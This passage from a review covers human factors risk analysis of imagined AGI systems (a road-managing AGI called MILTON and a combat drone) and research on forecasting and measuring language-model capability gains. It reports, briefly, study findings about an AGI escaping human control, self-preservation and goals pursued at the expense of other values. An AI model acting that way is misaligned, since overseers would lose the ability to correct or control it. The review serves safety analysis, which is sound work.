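McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks, and that since nobody was building an AGI to manage roads, there were no experts to ask. They also acknowledge leaving out interactions that did not involve MILTON, as well as the risks of connecting it to the internet, and they describe their 363 risks as "only a sub-set" of the possible ones. The method can also miss risks that break no link, such as a forged traffic report that arrives on time, because nothing prompts the analyst to consider them.

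### The combat drone

The same research group also imagined a military AGI. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed an uncrewed combat aircraft using broken nodes, the counterpart for abstraction hierarchies of the broken links method for networks. The analyst supposes that an entry in the hierarchy fails and works out the effects on the rest of the system.

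They found that the most critical risks would arise if the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or if it became "super intelligent" and people could no longer manage it, rather than from poor performance. An abstraction hierarchy is well suited to finding conflicts between goals and values, because it records both. An analyst can take one purpose, such as destroying a target, and ask which of the listed values would suffer if the aircraft pursued only that purpose.

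In their 2024 study of the drone, Salmon and colleagues used broken nodes and broken links together, and sorted the results into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement (usually understood as people losing abilities because they depend on machines). They think the processes armed forces already use to design equipment can deal with most of the performance risks. Goal alignment and superintelligence are new to conventional safety management. For risks existing processes cannot handle, they propose controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system of people and organisations around it.

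The superintelligence category fits awkwardly into work domain analysis, which relies on a reasonably stable account of what the equipment can do. With a superintelligence risk, that account may no longer hold. The analyst can record that the drone's abilities might outgrow its controls, but cannot say which abilities or write specific limits for them. It therefore makes sense that some of the proposed controls apply to developers and to society, because a designer who works only on the aircraft can do little about an ability that nobody has described.

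### One job for a general system

The group had earlier considered a much less confined AGI. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used the example of Prometheus, a fictional system from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Its makers use it to earn money online, build a media business and eventually take power. Salmon and colleagues considered fifteen categories of human factors method and concluded that every category could contribute to the design of such a system, although some methods would need extending.

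That was a judgement about what the methods might do. When members of the group carried out full analyses, they chose an AGI that manages roads and an AGI that flies a combat aircraft. Both are general in the sense that they have a broad range of abilities, but each has one job. The job gives the system definite purposes, such as making the roads safer and more efficient, which a public assistant lacks if its purpose is to help with whatever users ask.

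McLean and colleagues regard this as a strength, and criticize earlier research on AGI risk for rarely specifying what the system would do or where. Their criticism is fair, and the public relations risks are good evidence for it. But neither study answers the objection that general-purpose AI has no bounded domain, because the researchers assigned the system to a domain that already had a boundary, or at least one that analysts could draw.

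One could reply that the assignment is realistic. Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that autonomous systems have only bounded autonomy, just as people have only bounded rationality. This seems right for a weapon, since an armed force decides what the weapon is for, and a state that bought a MILTON would do the same. The argument is much less convincing for a product that millions of people use for their own purposes.

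The studies show that a bounded model can capture behaviour outside a system's stated goals, not only the ordinary hazards of its job. MILTON's goals are all about transport, yet 21 of the entries concern its escape from human control and three concern self-preservation. It is harder to say how much the method contributed to these findings, because researchers had been warning for years that an AGI might escape human control, and the authors knew those warnings well. The public relations risks are better evidence that the method itself can identify risks.

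Neither study can provide evidence about undiscovered abilities, because MILTON has only the abilities its inventors gave it. They could overlook a consequence of an ability, which the broken-links method helps to catch, but they could not test MILTON and find an ability they had never put in, as developers of real models do. An imagined system therefore leaves out one of the three grounds for the objection. McLean and colleagues do consider growth after release. They expect MILTON to keep learning and suggest that it might come to recommend eliminating the road transport system entirely. But this is a conjecture in their discussion, and the networks describe MILTON at a single moment.

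It is also impossible to say how complete the lists are without analysing a real system before release and later comparing the predicted risks with what went wrong. Miller and Feigh could show their models to flight controllers and try out their software in a simulation, but the MILTON team could do neither. Woods and Dekker's warning about the plurality of futures applies quite strongly to the MILTON team, because they analysed only one version of 2050, with one owner and one set of goals. A different team might have imagined a private company running the roads for profit and found different risks.

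### Whether the methods can keep up

Members of the teams behind the road and drone studies disagree about how well their methods would work for a real AGI. One worry is that most human factors methods are slow to carry out and produce a static picture, while an AGI might learn and change quickly, so the field needs to combine its methods with computer simulation. A more optimistic view is that narrow AI will become general gradually, so analysts can assess each new function as it arrives and its effects on existing functions. A third view is that traditional concepts could become redundant, because a mature AGI would probably design the ways people interact with it.

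On the optimistic view, analysts can deal with growing capability by keeping an inventory of the system's abilities up to date, so the inventory doesn't have to be complete at the start. This assumes that someone notices each new function soon after it appears, and that analysts can update the analysis before the next change. MILTON never changed, yet producing its hierarchy and networks took three workshops, a two-day meeting and several rounds of review.

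Some researchers in the field doubt that AGI is possible, or think it is the wrong thing to build. They would prefer narrow systems that each do one thing reliably, much as a handler trains one dog to find drugs and another to find bombs. This would solve the boundary problem, because the design would set each system's boundary, but it would give up the generality that makes people want general-purpose AI. Others think the more urgent danger is that people already overtrust chatbots because they mistake them for something close to AGI.

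Language models might make human factors methods faster. According to *Prototype of a Generative AI–Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis*, research that combines human factors analysis with language models has grown rapidly, and much of it is about automation and efficiency. These studies usually use the model as a tool for analysis, not as the system being analyzed. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios about a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator and then assessed the human errors that might occur. Two experts in the assessment method reviewed the results, which showed substantial knowledge of the domain.

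In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out risk assessments on their own, using two established methods that treat accidents as products of a whole system. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely. If later models do this well, a team could redo its analysis whenever a developer updates a system, and the methods' slowness would matter less. Analysts would still have to tell the model what the system is for, and they would need a way to find out what the system can do.

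## Experiments on predicting abilities before training

The best time to learn what a model will be able to do is before training, while the developer can still change the plan. An abstraction hierarchy needs a list of the model's abilities, which the design of a neural network does not provide. However, developers can cheaply train and test a series of small models, then extrapolate the results to a large one.

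A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training. The Marin team, which trains open models, forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less computation than the training run, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the published description of a smaller model in the series.

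Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and it does not belong to any level of the hierarchy. A designer needs to know whether the model will be able to write a working program or calculate a dose. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on particular tasks.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

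*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that task performance is unpredictable. The paper compiles published results for five families of language models on eight tests. In each test, researchers prompted the model with an instruction or a few solved examples and asked it to solve a new case. Small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better than chance.

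OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved sharply at arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects including history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

Developers can misjudge why a model failed a test and not foresee that a larger model of the same general type will do better. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the suggested redesign.

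The model size at which an ability appears can also change. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, possibly because its training data was better. One team first found that training models to follow written instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. An analyst therefore can't assign each ability a fixed model size at which it will appear.

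### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰:

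| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | about 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | about 82% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two mistakes per answer and adds about 11 points to the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer mistakes but adds about 70 points. A researcher who looks only at the last column sees an ability appear suddenly, though the model has been improving steadily. Schaeffer's team acknowledge that mistakes in real answers are not independent, but the formula still gives curves of roughly the right shape.

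"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models are a product of how answers are scored. The researchers gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Because a short test cannot distinguish a score of 0.1% from zero, they also generated more questions, and found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also produced an apparent emergent ability in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

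An article on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". This heading goes well beyond the paper, which states that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims of emergence look like mirages.

Later work from the same group cast further doubt on whether abilities can be predicted before training. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks (standard tests). On one set of science questions, the probability a model gave the right answer, among all possible outputs, tracked training computation closely for about 90% of questions. When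 the right answer was compared only with the listed wrong options, that share fell to 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong weakened the relationship further. To predict the score, a forecaster must therefore also predict how much probability the model will give each wrong option. Giving partial credit for the probability on the right answer did not restore the lost predictability.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring rule changes. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. The team trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that succeeded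 and one of models that failed, and the clusters remained under a continuous score. The team found a similar split on MMLU when they took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layer 80 times and trained it further each time.

The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but any single model could go from failure to success in one step. For some abilities, then, a forecaster can offer only a probability. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so an analyst told that an ability is 60% likely has to plan for both outcomes.

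### Why a smooth measure is not enough for safety

The all-or-nothing score is often the right one for safety. A program with two wrong tokens may not run at all, so a model that goes from 12% to 82% perfect answers has become far more useful to anyone who wants the program. A steady rise in some other measure does little to lessen that safety concern.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the general case using a hidden score *Z*, which improves smoothly with model size, and a threshold τ, above which the model succeeds at a task. The observed success rate is the probability that *Z* exceeds τ, and it can rise sharply even when *Z* rises slowly. To use this formula before training, an analyst has to know which task to measure and where the threshold lies.

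Thinking of the task and scoring it are both easy for addition. But to predict whether a model could help an amateur make a poison, someone has to think of that task, find a way to score it, and work out how many mistakes the amateur could spot and correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that they know of no studies on whether people's own judgements of a model's output have thresholds of this kind.

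A forecast for a named task covers only that task. This is a serious problem for work domain analysis, whose main attraction is that it covers events nobody has imagined. An analyst who filled the hierarchy with forecasts would be relying on a list of tasks at the level where the method is supposed to work without one.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

Predictions of performance on tasks that somebody has listed have a mixed but improving record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth way that the usual forecasting formulas assume. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell again, or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. A test of everyday knowledge gave an erratic curve in one research group's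 experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices and other different settings. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's later scores with a neural network instead of a formula chosen in advance. The network uses the model's scores at earlier checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Its use in design-stage analysis is limited because it can make a forecast only after the model's training has begun.

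Forecasts based on smaller models can be made earlier, and researchers usually measure how far they extrapolate by how much more computation the target model uses. Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of the models they measured. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were useful up to about 100 times the computation and unreliable beyond that.

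A method from November 2026 reaches further. On a hard test, small models all score near zero, which leaves a forecaster no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by helping the small models:

1. They take a test with worked solutions and show the model part of each solution, either the first portion or a version with some words hidden. In a third variant, a stronger model influences the choice of each token.
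2. They measure accuracy at many levels of help, for models of several sizes.
3. They fit a single S-shaped curve to all the results. Above a minimum score, accuracy depends on β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃, where *C* is the logarithm of the model's training computation (or of its size), *H* is the amount of help, and the βs are constants estimated from the data.
4. They set *H* to zero and read off the prediction for a larger model working without help.

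The method works because hints and model size have similar effects on performance, so a small model's results with a large hint help predict a large model's results with none. The team used Delphi models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation to predict that model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two much harder tests, using hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

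The standard method's errors could be very large. Using the two smallest models in one family, it predicted a score close to 100% on competition mathematics for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

The small error on the Delphi models depended on several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error in the third variant rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as one would expect from the work on random seeds. The largest Delphi model also used only about a third of the training computation of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the thousandfold extrapolation has been shown only at a fairly modest scale. The method also requires that someone has already written the test and its solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending it to AI agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish, but they have not tried this on safety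 tests.

Researchers have also tried to predict the abilities of later models, not just larger ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that only about the top 2% exceed for a given amount of training computation. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period, then checked it against models released in the next few months. On four of six tests it remained accurate, with coverage errors of no more than about 2%. On difficult mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so a forecast would soon have been too low. The checks covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had used.

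Instead of extrapolating scores, researchers can look inside the network for the beginnings of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) did this for induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. A simple warning sign gave no false alarms in ten training runs where the researchers had made the ability impossible. But it gave a false alarm in all ten runs on an artificial language they had built so that the preceding token was useful for another reason. A warning that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms in either set of runs, and it correctly ranked the runs by when the ability appeared. However, the researchers already knew how this mechanism works, and nobody has a comparable account of how a large model writes a persuasive letter or finds a flaw in a program.

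Training failures are hard to predict even after a run has begun. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first fifth of each curve from 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best language models did slightly better than curve-fitting on smooth loss curves and much better on noisy curves from reinforcement learning (training by reward). No method could reliably identify the runs that would fail. The forecasts covered loss and reward, so they don't directly measure how well anyone can predict abilities.

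### Discoveries after release

Each of these forecasts started from something a researcher had already decided to measure, so it can leave out abilities that are discovered later. GPT-3's developers described the model in 2020. An inventory of its abilities from that year would have omitted two that Wei and colleagues list as emergent and that researchers first reported in 2022. One was reasoning step by step without worked examples in the prompt, and the other was solving a hard problem by first breaking it into easier ones.

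Researchers also discovered late, in a 2021 study, that larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods. If that trend had continued, still larger models would have been worse. But DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the same test, while smaller Gopher models did not. The different format makes the comparison imperfect, but the GPT-3 trend was clearly a poor guide to how Gopher models would perform.

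Wei and colleagues wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks language models can do from a prompt. A few cases cannot show how often people discover a model's abilities late, and it is hard to see what could, since nobody can count the abilities that remain undiscovered. The two reasoning abilities also depended on new ways of prompting, so part of what looks like late discovery may be improvement in how people use a finished model.

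### Whether broad categories would be enough

The forecasts work best for established tests with clear right answers, especially when worked solutions exist. For some of these tests, developers can now predict the score of a model trained with 100 to 1,000 times more computation than the models used to make the forecast, often to within a few percentage points. This research does not forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test.

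Analysts may not need to forecast each task, however, because the entries in a domain model are categories, such as cooking, and not instances, such as boiling pasta. If "arithmetic" and "programming" were specific enough entries in a domain model for AI, forecasting would be much easier. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team cite earlier work in which average scores across dozens of varied benchmarks followed clearer trends than scores on individual tasks.

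A task category is less useful for predicting what a language model can do than for predicting what a kitchen can do. A stove that can heat water for pasta can heat it for rice. But in Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and needed 175 billion for four and five digits. Listing "addition" as an ability of the smaller model would have been misleading. A useful entry has to include a level of difficulty, which brings back the problem of forecasting particular scores. "Programming" covers both repairing a web page and writing a program to break into one, and an analyst can't infer much about either task from a good forecast of the average.

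Broad categories are more useful if analysts assume that the model will be highly capable at everything they can name. They can then look for limits that would still hold, such as withholding the tools through which an ability would do harm. This assumption needs no forecast, and a surprisingly capable model is less likely to overturn it. However, analysts must then give up limits that rely on the model being unable to do something, and the lower levels of the hierarchy are supposed to supply those limits.

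## Experiments on capability gains after training

Once a model exists, analysts can test it instead of forecasting what it will do, and enter the results in the lower levels of the hierarchy. Those entries stay correct until the system's abilities change, which can happen in three ways:

- Someone gives the same model better tools, better prompts or more computation for each answer. The weights (another name for the network's parameters) stay the same.
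- The developer trains the same model further, which changes the weights.
- The provider puts a new model behind the same product.

Version names don't reliably show which of these has happened. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a new number but described the model, with "extended thinking" turned off, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The research group Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) treats it as plausible that the newer model is the older one with further training.

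### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator and a better prompt improve a model in different ways, and researchers test them on different tasks. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more training computation would have bought the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it as follows:

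1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Prompting the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to reason step by step raised its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about nine times as much computation. The prompt therefore improved the score by at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training computation, without changing the model's weights.

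Further training could also require little computation. Researchers made WebGPT by training GPT-3 on demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. This took about 0.01% of the original training computation and produced a gain of about 13 on one set of questions. Toolformer, a smaller model, learned to use five tools for about 0.1% of its original training computation. Its gain was over 20 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but it did not improve significantly at translation, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

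Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Where further training was necessary, it typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. These figures describe models from about 2020 to 2023, and they were rough even then. Davidson's team took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their own techniques. The team also thinks its figure for step-by-step prompting is too high, partly because the largest PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size, and newer models gave smaller gains.

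The measure also fails when a tool lets a system do something new, which is the case that matters most to a domain analyst. One team connected GPT-4 to web search and a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting system planned and ran chemical experiments, including the synthesis of several substances. Compute-equivalent gain can show how much a system has improved at something it could already do, but no amount of training would let a language model pour liquids without equipment, so the ratio has no meaningful value here.

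Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on and off without changing the weights, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about three from each. Extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, so customers pay more for each question they ask with it on.

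Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which model a reasoning model was built from. It also found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests it tracks, so an analyst cannot apply a single multiplier to every ability in a hierarchy.

Further training may now take relatively more computation than it did in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% more training computation than their predecessors, a much higher upper limit than the survey's 1%. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 and concentrated on scaling up post-training.

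### The same model in different software

Many recent measurements concern agent software, the program around a model that assembles what it reads, runs its tools and decides when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which only this software changed. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, ran the same models in up to four software packages. Some of the results were:

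| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 34% | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 69.8% | 92.3% | *PolyWorkBench* |

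On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used the same software. Changing the software changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. At least on this test, then, replacing a deployment's software could change its performance more than switching to a rival model.

Zhang and colleagues chose striking cases to argue for a position. Other results are less dramatic. GLM-5.1's scores on PolyWorkBench differed by less than one point across packages. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek tested its own model and found that it performed well across eight software configurations. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that two developers' specialised packages did not beat METR's default software.

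Newer models might depend less on the software around them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one programming test, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The 22-point spread for the newer Opus 4.8 on PolyWorkBench counts against this as a general rule. Some differences are also partly due to chance. In a trial with 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the software moved a model's average score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale, while a single run had noise of about 0.133.

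Adding tools does not always help either. In one case collected by Zhang and colleagues, the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Removing a tool still prevents the agent from doing anything that only that tool made possible, but a designer who removes one for safety should not assume that the agent will get worse at everything else.

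For a safety analysis, a change in how the model does a task may matter more than a change in its score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two packages on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. In one package, the model took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In the other, it took 21% from such text and looked at a figure in 31% of runs. If a hospital's letter-writing tool began reading blood results from an image instead of a database, staff would need to look for different mistakes, even though the tool's purpose and model were the same.

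### A new model behind the same product

METR measures progress between models with the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and found the human time at which that chance was 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It may finish them in minutes, and it may fail some much shorter tasks.

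Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company took twelve months to design and approve a coding agent, time horizons would double about 3.3 times in that period at that rate, an increase of about tenfold. If the best model at the start could do half of all two-hour tasks, the best model at the end could do half of all 20-hour tasks.

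METR's own results include a difference of about this size. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. A year later, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The match with a tenfold rise is partly luck, because the later figure comes from new, harder tasks and the earlier estimate had a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

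The illustration compares successive models. The company's agent does not become ten times more capable over the year if the company keeps the model it analysed, but it might if the provider replaces the model behind the same product name. Analysts may have relied on the old agent usually getting stuck within a few hours and needing an engineer, who would then see what it had done. The upgrade could remove that unplanned check.

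The doubling rate is fairly secure, but it is harder to say what a tenfold rise means. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly rise between about 8 and 13 times. The older trend for 2019 to 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with a doubling every 196 days, would give a yearly rise of a little under four times.

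A tenfold rise in time horizon also does not always reflect the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and current models are already well past 30 minutes.

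The trend may not carry over to work outside software, or even to messier software work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' figures. A company with a coding agent has to take seriously the possibility of a tenfold improvement in a year, though a hospital should not expect this of its letter-writing tool.

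### Where the changes enter the hierarchy

These changes mostly affect the bottom two levels of the abstraction hierarchy, physical objects and object-related processes:

| Change | Physical objects | Object-related processes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | A new entry | New entries for what the tool does and what the model can do with it | Deployer, or a user with permission |
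| Better prompt or more computation | No change | Existing entries cover harder tasks; occasionally a new entry | Anyone who writes prompts or controls the settings |
| New agent software | A replaced entry | The model may use different processes for the same job | Deployer or software supplier |
| Further training | A new version of the model | New skills, and possible changes to old ones | Developer, or a customer allowed to train the model |
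| New model | A replaced entry | Every entry about the model needs testing again | Provider, or a deployer who chooses the model |

New tools are the easiest change to analyse, because somebody knows what they do. But the analyst must also consider the tool together with the model. GPT-4 could already write a procedure for making a chemical and the laboratory robot could move liquids, but only the two together could carry out the procedure.

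New skills are easier to miss, because further training or a better prompt can add a skill without adding an object. The upper levels usually stay the same through all these changes, so a design-stage description can be out of date about what the system can do but still correct about what it is for.

### Freezing a deployment

An organisation can try to stop its analysis from going out of date by freezing the model version, tools and permissions. This works well against further training and new models, because someone has to install the new weights. It is less reliable against improvements that don't change the weights, such as step-by-step prompting, which any user who can type freely can try without installing anything.

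Some agents also add to their own abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It writes small programs for particular actions, saves them in a library and combines them into more complex ones. It gains abilities this way while its weights and original tools stay the same. A freeze on such an agent would also have to cover its memory, its saved programs, the agent software and the computation it may use. Even a complete freeze would not address undiscovered abilities that the model already has.

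Providers may also withdraw old versions. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. An organisation that runs downloadable weights on its own computers avoids this problem, but has to maintain the system itself.

A company that freezes its model also falls behind as better models come out. Suppose the company with the coding agent chooses the newest model at the start of each twelve-month cycle and runs these cycles back to back. Its model is a year old when it enters service and two years old when it is replaced. At METR's rate, the best available models would by then have time horizons about 100 times longer. With a three-month cycle, the gap would be at most about threefold. Either gap might be harmless for a tool that already writes good discharge letters, but a company whose competitors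 use the newer models will be under more pressure to skip the analysis.

### Re-analysing after a change

The alternative is to let the system change and repeat the affected parts of the analysis each time. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this can save work. METR had already judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It then checked whether the new model was an incremental step, and found no changes critical to those risks in its affordances (roughly, what it has the means to do), architecture or training incentives.

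Such a check depends on information that the developer may not share with ordinary customers. METR received sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. A company that rents a model over the internet might learn only that a new version is available, so it would have to rely more on its own tests.

Testing is becoming more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars. Limiting a deployment to one narrow job has the practical advantage of requiring far fewer tests.

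Analysts also have to decide which changes call for a new analysis. One may be needed even if the system's overall score hasn't changed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that new agent software can change which tasks a system solves without improving its total. An upgraded hospital tool could make fewer spelling mistakes but more dosing mistakes and still get the same score. Analysts would need to compare results task by task and test the whole deployed system instead of the model alone.

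An organisation can combine the two approaches by keeping the old version in service until it has analysed the new one, but only if it controls when the change happens. Users of a public assistant generally do not control this, and they may receive a new model before anyone outside the provider can test it.

Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" to allow for untested improvements, in which a developer adds protective measures before a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. A deployer could similarly set permissions to suit a somewhat more capable model than the one it tested. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because Davidson and colleagues could not say how much all the possible enhancements combined might improve a model.

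## Usage records and incidents outside the planned use

For a public assistant, the top level of the abstraction hierarchy stays vague because casual users bring their own purposes. But if those users mostly want the same few things, an analyst could write those purposes down. OpenAI and Anthropic have published large studies of real conversations that provide evidence on whether they do.

### What people ask chatbots to do

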